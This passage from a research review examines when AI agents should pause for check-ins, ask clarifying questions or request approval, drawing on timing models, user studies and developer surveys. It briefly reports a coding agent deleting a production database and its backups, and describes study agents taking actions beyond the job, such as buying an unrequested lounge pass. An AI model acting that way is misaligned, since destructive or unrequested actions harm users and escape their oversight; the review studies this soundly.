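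Suppose the user has approved everything up to step *i* and the next check-in comes after step *j*. If the durations are the same for every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *check* + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, for each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *inspect* + *explain* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

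P(no error) is the product of the accuracies of all the steps in the stretch. P(first error at *m*) is the chance that every step before *m* is right and *m* is wrong. *V* is the expected time from a given step to the end when later check-ins are chosen to minimize it. *V* appears at the end of the formula because the agent restarts from the last correct step, and the redone steps can go wrong too.

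The program works backwards from the last step, which is always followed by a check. For each earlier step, it tries every possible next check-in and keeps the quickest. It can leave out *explain*, because someone has to explain each error whenever it is found, and the agent's first run through the steps, because that takes the same time under any schedule.

For example, Zhou and colleagues simulated image editing with 10 seconds for a check, 3 for inspecting a step and 10 for redoing one. If each step is 80% accurate and the user checks after every two steps, there is a 20% chance that the first step is wrong, which means inspecting one step and redoing two (23 seconds). There is a 16% chance that only the second is wrong, which means inspecting two and redoing one (16 seconds). Including the 10-second check, the average is about 17 seconds. Checking the redone work, and sometimes repairing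 it again, raises the average to about 25 seconds for each pair of steps, or 98 for a task of eight steps.

The same calculation for other schedules shows how the best spacing widens as the agent improves.

| Accuracy of each step | Check every step | Every 2 steps | Every 4 steps | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 126 s | 98 s | 102 s | 138 s |
| 90% | 100 s | 66 s | 57 s | 68 s |
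| 99% | 82 s | 42 s | 23 s | 16 s |

When errors are uncommon, a rough formula gives nearly the same answer. A user who checks every *L* steps spends *check* / *L* seconds per step on checking. An error will typically be about halfway through the stretch, so it means inspecting about half the steps and redoing about half. The total is lowest when

*L* ≈ √(2 × *check* / (error rate × (*inspect* + *redo*)))

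With the durations above, *L* is about 4 when one step in ten fails and about 12 when one in a hundred does. The gap between check-ins should double only when the agent makes a quarter as many errors.

### What more reliable agents would change

Zhou and colleagues set their agents' accuracy at 87.5% per step for an eight-step shopping task, 91% for 12 steps of image editing and 93% for 16 steps of a cooking game. At those rates, an agent would complete a whole task without an error only 31% to 34% of the time. This was in line with benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old.

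In the paper's calculations for a 16-step task, the model schedules a check-in after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or below. The number of check-ins falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final one is left. So if the goal is to save time, a sufficiently reliable agent may not need to pause during tasks as short as the ones in the experiment.

People also give better agents longer tasks, though. An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error, and the rough formula gives an interval of about 12 steps between check-ins. Confirming 12 steps of work on a company's accounts could take far longer than 10 seconds, which would lengthen the interval.

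### The experiment with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent so they could control when it made a mistake. Participants from a university community supervised it in three kinds of task: buying a list of items, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking game. In each, they tried both a single check at the end and the check-ins the model recommended. The two versions of each task had different content but an error at the same point. When participants found the faulty step, they marked it and the agent redid the rest.

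| | Shopping | Image editing | Overcooked | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, check only at the end | 273 s | 233 s | 314 s | 265 s |
| Average time, check-ins along the way | 225 s | 216 s | 265 s | 229 s |
| Time saved | 17.4% | 7.5% | 15.6% | 13.54% |

All of these savings were statistically significant, but the evidence was much stronger for shopping (p < 0.001) than for image editing (p = 0.024) or Overcooked (p = 0.044). People spent more time confirming when there were several check-ins, but they saved more time than this added by spending 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on waiting for the agent to redo steps. Each confirmation was 38% shorter on average because there was less to review.

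The time saved by check-ins depended more on when the error occurred than on the type of task. Check-ins shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early, but by only 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the user had already stopped to approve work that was fine.

Afterwards, 39 people preferred the check-ins, seven preferred to check only at the end and two had no preference. Most agreed that check-ins saved time (71%) and made the task less mentally demanding (63%), and 77% disagreed that they disrupted the flow. Diagnosis took only 9% of the total time but seems to have affected preferences more than that share would suggest. One participant found it confusing to check only at the end because they did not know which step to look at. Another compared the agent to a new employee, whose work they would want to see at intermediate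 stages until it had been right several times.

### How far the result applies

The 13.54% figure depends on how often the agent fails. Every run in the timed comparison contained an error, but at the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have none. Check-ins would only slow those runs down, while runs with two or three errors would have the opposite effect on the figure. The researchers also fixed much of the time in advance by assigning each step a duration of 10 or 20 seconds. They report sessions of about 15 minutes, but six runs of average length would take almost 25 minutes, so participants may not have sat through all the waiting time included in the results.

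Participants tried only one alternative, checking at the end, so the experiment supports having some check-ins but can't show that people would notice the difference between the model's schedule and a simpler one. Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedule with randomly placed check-ins in a simulation. The best random schedule, which had the same number of check-ins, was only slightly slower. An agent that paused every few steps might do almost as well, as long as it paused about the right number of times.

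The comparison may also understate how often real agents stop. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as e-mail. Its users would get some chances to step in, but the timing would depend on the action, not on how much unchecked work had built up. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three other systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person involved outperformed agents working alone.

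The more important limit for underspecified requests is that participants already knew what the right result was. They had a shopping list, and the agent had either bought the items or it hadn't, so they didn't have to decide whether a more expensive stapler was worth it. In the study with eight people, an agent booking a hotel sometimes chose one that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants found it hard to say whether this was an error. The model doesn't account for such ambiguous results. A check-in would let the user object to the hotel, but asking about location and price before the search might have made the objection unnecessary.

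### What experienced developers say they want

Programmers who use coding agents have more experience of long delegated tasks than most people. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 of them, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worry was subtle bugs that get past review (13 people), followed by losing their own understanding of the code (12).

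The preference for milestones roughly fits the result from Zhou and colleagues. A milestone is a point that means something to the programmer, such as a finished plan or a passing test, while the timing model might stop the agent halfway through a feature because enough errors could have built up. The survey was also small and didn't test whether people worked better when consulted at milestones. Some developers follow agents much more closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed changes step by step.

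Shukla and colleagues used their survey to design Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a programmer's approvals and refusals when to check in. They evaluated it without human participants, using two invented programmers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave Hedwig 20 made-up decisions from each and had a language model judge which of 11 edits called for a check-in. For the cautious programmer, Hedwig checked in on all four edits that needed it and on two that didn't. For the permissive one, it checked in four times when none was needed. The test shows that the agent can adapt to a history of decisions, but not whether a real programmer would like the result.

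### Questions and a plan before the work

Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes what it will do and waits for approval. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in their Excel assistant with 24 regular spreadsheet users. One version asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan of up to seven short steps, which the user could edit, approve or run in part. The other version started work immediately. Each person used both, either to build a budget and a schedule or to choose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

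| | Questions and plan first | Work starts immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Average turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements given in answer to a question | 37% | 1% |
| New requirements given after seeing a plan | 7% | – |
| New requirements given after seeing the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

People mentioned about the same number of requirements with or without the questions, so the questions mostly led them to say earlier what they would otherwise have said after seeing the result. The final spreadsheets had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them. People still preferred the version with questions and a plan on almost every measure, including enjoyment and how well they could communicate what they wanted, although it took about 18% longer.

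The plan seems to have contributed less than the questions did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only ten of the 24 changed anything in the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly. Fourteen spoke positively about being able to edit it, so people may value the control even when they don't use it. But Kumar and colleagues didn't test questions without a plan or a plan without questions, and they gave participants a more extensive introduction to the planning version.

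An earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), gives a better idea of what plan approval does by itself. In it, 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or change each action as it went along, some could do both, and the rest neither.

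Letting people edit the plan didn't reliably help. It improved one faulty plan, in which a single step contained two currency transactions and the agent would have carried out only one. But people also made perfect plans worse. When asked to set and change alarms, the agent succeeded 95% of the time without help and 75% after people were allowed to edit its plan. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no involvement, 47% with plan editing, 53% with approval of each action and 56% with both, but these differences weren't statistically significant. People who were involved at both stages found the work more demanding.

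Approving each action did help on a task involving a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have seen from the plan. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people supervised the actions.

A faulty plan can look right. In the study by He and colleagues, between 79% and 97% of people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each of the three faulty ones to produce a correct outcome. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and some of the plans' faults came from formatting rules that a current agent wouldn't need. A better agent would write fewer faulty plans, but its remaining mistakes might be just as hard to spot.

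### When an answer comes too late

How long an agent can wait to ask a question depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested this in more than 6,000 agent runs, with no human participants. The researchers removed a piece of information from each request and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. They counted a task as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

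On a set of tasks that required various software tools, information about the goal was valuable mainly at the start. Agents succeeded 78% of the time when they learned the goal after 10% of the work, almost as often as with a complete request (80%). When they learned it after 30%, success fell to 50%, and after 70% it was no better than if they had never been told (about 40%). Information about which data to use kept some of its value for longer. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they received it early and 36% when they received it halfway through, compared with 33% without it. When they received it after 90% of the work, success fell to 25%, perhaps because the correction disrupted work that was nearly finished. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks.

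The agents tended to ask late. In separate sessions, they worked on office tasks and were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent that asks about the goal that late may have already done most of the work that depends on the answer.

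These runs measure how useful an answer is to the agent, but not how much the question interrupts the user. None of these experiments put the same question to people both before and during the work, so they don't show how much more bothersome the later question would be. Sometimes the agent can't ask beforehand because it doesn't discover the question until it is partway through. The agent in the study by Peng and colleagues, for example, couldn't know there were several sparkling waters to choose from until it reached the shop's website.

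## Do higher stakes make people want more questions?

People say they want an agent to consult them more when the stakes are higher, but they don't reliably review what it asks them carefully when it does. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and permission choices rather than from experiments that raise the stakes of a task. It also covers whether people want to approve an agent's actions much more than whether they want it to ask what they meant.

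"High stakes" can refer to severity, reversibility or accountability. Severity is how much harm a mistake does. Wasting €400 on a hotel is more severe than wasting €40. Reversibility is whether the user can undo the mistake, so a €400 room with free cancellation is a smaller risk than the same room without it. Accountability is whether the user has to answer for the result. Someone who books the wrong room for their manager may mind more than someone who books it for themselves, even if cancelling takes one click. The expected-cost rule covers severity and reversibility through the cost of repair, but it covers accountability only if someone assigns a value to the embarrassment.

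### When developers want an agent to stop

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use AI coding agents, half of them daily. Asked when an agent should pause and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions, which is the closest the survey came to asking about clarifying questions.

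These preferences may depend on what has gone wrong before as well as on how bad a mistake could be. Among developers who said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. But developers who stepped in to stop risky commands weren't significantly more likely to want any particular check-in. Only 34% gave risky commands as a reason for stepping in, while 65% gave misunderstandings, perhaps because agents attempt risky commands less often or permission settings block them first.

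The developers also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% gave a 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. Wu, Wermke and colleagues estimated that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings and differences between activities for 2.1%.

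Stakes may still matter a lot, because the type of activity is a poor measure of them. Testing a game and testing a heart monitor both count as testing. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error, but it could also include cases in which a developer supervises some activities more closely than usual because a mistake there would be serious. It is safer to conclude only that people differ a lot in how much freedom they generally give an agent, and that the type of work is a poor predictor of how much they will give it.

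### What developers approve without looking closely

In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so developers seem to take somewhat more care with sensitive actions.

Developers with more reason to worry did not review agents' actions more closely. About a third of the developers worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew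 of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

There may be good reasons for some of this. A medical software team might test every change before release, so one approval matters less than in a small project with no other checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also suggest that some developers pay less attention to approvals because they watch the agent's work and interrupt when necessary. The survey can't test either explanation.

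Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported a similar mix of caution and haste. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully in general, and 20.6% approved them by default. These answers are compatible, since the same person might study a request to delete files and skim the rest. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

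People also can't adjust their attention to the stakes if the prompt doesn't show what the stakes are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave people too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine even if the script would delete something.

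In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may both inspect diffs and review sensitive actions closely.

### How far to trust the survey

All of these figures are self-reported. Approving an action without close review can be sensible when the action is familiar or the agent is working on a disposable copy of the files. The researchers asked about some safeguards, but not about lists of actions that developers had approved in advance.

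The sample may not represent developers in general. Wu, Wermke and colleagues recruited 124 of the 203 participants through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and the rest through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly two-thirds of those who gave their country lived in the United States. People who had stopped using coding agents were not eligible.

The researchers also screened unusually heavily, keeping about a third of the 583 submissions. The largest cut removed 251 people from the social media group who had finished in under 13 minutes. That probably excluded many careless or fake answers, but it may also have excluded some genuine developers who worked quickly. In the remaining social media group, some of the estimates behind the results on risk were too uncertain to rule out the possibility of no difference.

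Respondents who left a box unticked also didn't necessarily oppose a check-in. The 35% who didn't ask for one before changes to critical code may include people who never work on critical code and people who assumed that their permission settings already covered it. Similarly, the survey doesn't show that the 43% who didn't choose ambiguous instructions would rather have the agent guess.

### Sharing data with an imaginary assistant

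Some evidence from outside programming comes from permission choices for everyday tasks. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant that needed their data to carry out requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details. For each piece of data, people could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it.

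The table combines the two answers that included "ask me next time". The percentages are averages over people's permission decisions, not shares of people.

| Area | Always share | Ask me next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 41.5% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 43.4% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 49.1% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 55.8% | 12.0% |
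| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 60.6% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 61.5% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 60.9% | 16.9% |

People gave the assistant much less freedom with financial data than with entertainment data. They wanted it to ask again about as often for financial data as for work and social data, and the main difference was that they more often refused outright to share financial data. An assistant that responds to higher stakes only by asking more questions will keep asking some people about data they never want to share.

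People chose "always share" for nearly half of the health decisions, which is also more than a simple link with stakes would predict, since health data can be very private. The health category includes fitness and diet apps as well as hospital bookings, so the average may hide large differences. In finance, people often refused to share Social Security numbers but allowed access to less sensitive details, such as tax filing status.

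In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. The share of people who chose "always share" at least once was 82.8% in the other 15 questions and 74.4% in these five. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%. Having fewer chances to choose "always share" in only five questions may partly explain the first change, but it can't explain why more people chose "never share". At least some people seem to have noticed the needless requests and become more cautious.

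When people wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, so a permission prompt protects people only if they can tell whether the request makes sense.

The study compares tasks that differ in many ways besides stakes. A film recommendation and a tax return need different data, and people may have different amounts of experience with each. The researchers also asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand and included a warning with every permission question, which probably made people more cautious than they would be at home. Participants didn't share real data, and according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the responses, they imagined an assistant in the year 2049.

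### Choosing to be asked, then saying yes

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recorded what people said they wanted and then what they did. The 113 participants, all in the United States and none working in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and other errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the job and seven went beyond it, such as buying an airport lounge pass the user hadn't requested.

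One group of 34 people decided on every action, and in another group a model approved some of the actions. A third group of 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind of action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending.

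When the agent then asked them about actions that went beyond the job, they approved 133 of 199 (67%). The people who decided on every action approved 40%.

| Action that went beyond the job | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people who had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
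| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Both groups were selective, approving the harmless phone call most often and the public post least often. But they approved permanently deleting an old timesheet about as often as a $12 purchase, so there is no clear sign that they were stricter about actions they couldn't undo. The timesheet may have seemed too trivial to worry about.

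It isn't clear why the people who had set rules approved more. Those who objected most to the agent reading private information could have chosen "never", leaving people who were more willing to approve. That can't explain much of the difference in approvals for spending, because only four people chose anything other than "ask" there. Yan also recruited extra people for the group that set rules after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

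Choosing "ask" and then saying yes is consistent, since people may want the final say and then decide that they like the lounge pass. They also had no money at risk in a simulation. The results show that people who strongly prefer to be asked may still approve actions outside their original request.

A prompt can be worthwhile even if people approve most of what it shows them. The people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. If each unwanted action takes 20 minutes to undo, then by the expected-cost rule, an eight-second prompt that stops a third of them saves time once more than 2% of actions are unwanted. If each takes two minutes to undo, the threshold is 20%.

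### Can the user undo it, and who answers for it?

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is a small study, but it comes closest to separating severity from reversibility. In it, 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files and send messages. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes, according to the researchers | What the agent did | Wish for the agent to ask first (1–5) |
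|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Searched files | 2.85 |
| E-mail a professor | Moderate | Wrote and sent the message | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | Moderate | Made a recommendation | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | Low | Wrote a schedule | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready | High | Identified the final version and looked for missing materials | 2.40 |

The wish for the agent to ask was weakest in the task with the highest stakes. In that task the agent only identified the file, so the student could check it before submitting anything, but the e-mail in the other task had already reached the professor. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be consulted when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that severity alone isn't enough. One student who had told the agent to send the e-mail still thought it should have waited for someone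 to review the message.

Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The students also gave their ratings after the agent had sent the e-mail without a preview, so the 4.65 may partly reflect an unpleasant surprise. They rated the e-mail the least successful of the five results and may have wanted a chance to improve it.

Asking a user to approve an action, such as a deletion, doesn't make it any easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action and approval as part of the system's oversight. But users can lower the stakes by making mistakes recoverable, and then they have less need for questions. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* used backups and version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, for this reason.

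These protections work only if the agent can't destroy them too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. No user could have stepped in once the deletion started, so only a question beforehand or a limit on the agent's access would have helped.

There is less evidence on accountability. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues in which 448 Microsoft developers said they would accept less autonomy from AI on work they were responsible for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of participants said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects, but mistakes at work may also do more damage, which could explain some of that caution.

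People who are responsible for the result don't always check it carefully before approving it, either. In the survey of 203 developers, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Yet 50% said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### An experiment that changes only the stakes

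No published experiment appears to vary the stakes of the same request and measure whether people want the assistant to ask questions. Researchers have varied the stakes of other decisions made with AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), all participants did the same diagnosis task with AI recommendations, but one group read that the disease was life-threatening and another that it was mild. The researchers also used payments to make the outcome matter more. They measured how much participants relied on the AI, not whether participants wanted it to consult them.

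*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that added monetary stakes to questions people could decline to answer. In one of them, people asked for AI advice substantially less often when money was at stake. This suggests that higher stakes can make people rely more on themselves, but asking an AI for advice is different from answering its questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that people's preferences about check-ins reflected how important and difficult they thought the task was, though the experiment didn't vary the stakes.

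A direct test could use one vague hotel request and vary the price, whether the booking is refundable, and whether the room is for the participant or their manager. Participants would choose whether the assistant asks or goes ahead, ideally with some of their own money at risk. The researchers would also need to record how closely participants check the booking, since answering questions may make them check less.

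The test should offer clarifying questions and permission prompts separately, since higher stakes might increase demand for one but not the other. Someone about to spend €400 may insist on approving the payment but not want to answer questions about the neighbourhood.

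## Do experienced users want to be asked less?

Experienced users of coding agents seem to want fewer requests for approval, but there is little evidence that they want fewer questions about their goals. The kind of experience also matters, because knowing the subject, having practice with AI tools and being clear about one's own goal don't always go together.

Suppose a lawyer and a tenant each ask an assistant for a lease clause that lets the tenant leave early. The lawyer knows the usual conditions of such clauses and can answer almost any question about them, but may have already covered them in the request. The lawyer may not know which conditions the client would accept. The tenant is moving abroad in September and has a very clear goal, but may not know what "vacant possession" means. The tenant may also use AI every day, while the lawyer has hardly tried it.

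An expert can therefore answer more questions but may need fewer. The expected-cost rule shows how this works when a request has two possible readings and the assistant does whatever the answer says. Asking is then cheaper when

chance of a wrong guess > cost of the question / cost of repair + share of answers that are wrong

Suppose the lawyer answers in 10 seconds, is right 98% of the time, and can fix a bad clause in a minute. The assistant should then ask if its chance of being wrong is above about 19%. Suppose the tenant takes 20 seconds to answer and would need half an hour to sort out a bad clause. If the tenant doesn't understand the question and picks an answer at random, the threshold is about 51%. With only two possible readings, the assistant's best guess can't be wrong more than half the time, so the question is never worth asking. If the assistant instead asks whether the tenant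 can definitely empty the flat by the last day, and 90% of such answers are right, the threshold falls to about 11%. The assistant should therefore be readier to ask the tenant than the lawyer, provided the tenant can understand the question.

### Practice with AI tools

The largest set of evidence on practice comes from the logs of Claude Code, a coding agent, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

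Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have found the setting that turns off these requests. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

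The most experienced users were also unusually active. These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been willing to trust the agent from the start, and many people who disliked it had probably stopped using it.

Automatic approval removes permission prompts, but users who turn it on may still want the agent to ask clarifying questions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were giving the agent missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. In some of those cases, the user may have been answering a question that the agent should have asked. The sample covers users in general, though, so experienced users may have had different reasons for interrupting.

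The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval or confirmation (11%). If experienced users bring harder tasks, they may get more questions than beginners, whether or not they want them. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

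Users don't always interrupt more as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could account for much of that change.

These logs come from the product's own developer, and Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. They also record users' behaviour rather than their preferences, and someone who turns off approval may find the prompts useless, have other safeguards, or just be impatient. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to fields such as law and medicine, where checking the result can take considerable effort. A lawyer can't check a lease clause by running a test, for example, as a programmer can with code.

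### What developers say they would allow

Surveys give a better idea of what people want, though they too have mostly asked about AI's autonomy rather than the questions it asks. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 responses on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. Two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with the results. In the median response, the developer would let AI produce the work but had to approve it before it took effect.

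Developers with more AI experience were more willing to give up that approval, as were those more comfortable with risk. A typical difference in AI experience (one standard deviation) raised the odds of giving it up by 29%, and the same difference in risk tolerance raised them by 46%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. Years of software experience made no significant difference. But an earlier study of automated helpers on the code-hosting site GitHub, cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, found that more experienced developers were more receptive to autonomy, so the evidence on professional experience is mixed.

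Developers who identified more with a task, by contrast, allowed the assistant less autonomy. One enjoyed the challenge of programming and so didn't want to hand over a design and get back finished code. An expert may therefore want the assistant to consult them even when it would have guessed correctly, which the expected-cost rule doesn't account for.

All the participants worked for one company that encourages AI use, and the researchers excluded people with no AI experience. The scale also measures autonomy, which is different from tolerance for clarifying questions. An agent that asked five questions about a new feature, then built and released it without approval, would still count as highly autonomous.

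A second survey shows more clearly which decisions people keep for themselves. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked people in software development who should do each of 19 kinds of work. They compared 171 people who used coding agents at least monthly with 69 who didn't.

| Share who would give the work mainly or entirely to the human | Agent users | Non-users |
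|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 96% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 95% |
| Writing and improving task descriptions | 64% | 72% |
| Implementing changes and checking them with tests | 15% | 59% |
| Making routine fixes and tidying code | 8% | 46% |
| Tracing how parts of the code work | 7% | 42% |

Agent users were much more willing than non-users to share or hand over the work of carrying out a task, but only slightly more willing to let an agent help decide the task's goal. Clarifying questions are mostly about the goal. So as people gain experience with agents, they may become less interested in approving each edit but remain just as interested in setting the goal.

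Using agents may not have caused these differences, since people who already trusted them were more likely to start. But 68% of the users agreed that they were willing to let AI tools do more work as they gained experience with them. Their concern about relying too much on AI didn't decrease with heavier use.

Ververs and colleagues also asked people to choose between a clean division of labour and close collaboration with the agent. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards collaboration for a familiar change that was easy to check, compared with 78% for work on unfamiliar code with subtle requirements. Among non-users, the figures were 31% and 67%, so the type of task made much more difference than whether people used agents. Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the increase, because mistakes would also be harder to spot in the second situation.

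Close collaboration also doesn't necessarily mean answering the agent's questions. When 154 people described how they wanted to work, the most common form of collaboration was for the developer to question the agent until they understood its work. One person complained about agents that "ask questions the repository could answer" but still wanted the agent to bring them a few important decisions when the work was unfamiliar.

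The percentages are only rough. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany.

### Knowledge of the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to separate knowledge of the subject from skill at programming. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. On this scale, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a Python task if they know exactly which accounting rules the program must enforce, while a senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner.

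Each message from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts seem to give instructions that keep the agent working longer, which fits the idea that they need fewer questions. But much of the gap may come from differences in their tasks. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and other factors, Anthropic found about 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

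The expertise ratings also mix knowledge of the subject with clarity about the goal. Claude based them partly on how precisely people framed their directions, and a tenant with a firm plan might score higher on that than a lawyer who isn't sure what the client will accept. Because precise directions leave less to clarify, people rated as more expert would tend to need fewer questions even if knowledge of the subject made no difference.

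Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions by the strictest measure, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, while people rated intermediate or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into difficulties, 19% of novices gave up before the agent had written any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so recognising beginners might help an assistant more than telling competent users and experts apart.

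A question can help a beginner only if they can answer it. People with health questions, for example, can usually report their symptoms and medicines. But a beginner asked to choose between two database designs may not be able to give a useful answer. The assistant could instead ask how many people will use the program, then choose the design itself.

In the product search study by Zou and colleagues, people sometimes answered questions wrongly even though they had chosen categories they knew, so an assistant should check an expert's answer before accepting it.

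### One default, a setting or a learned preference?

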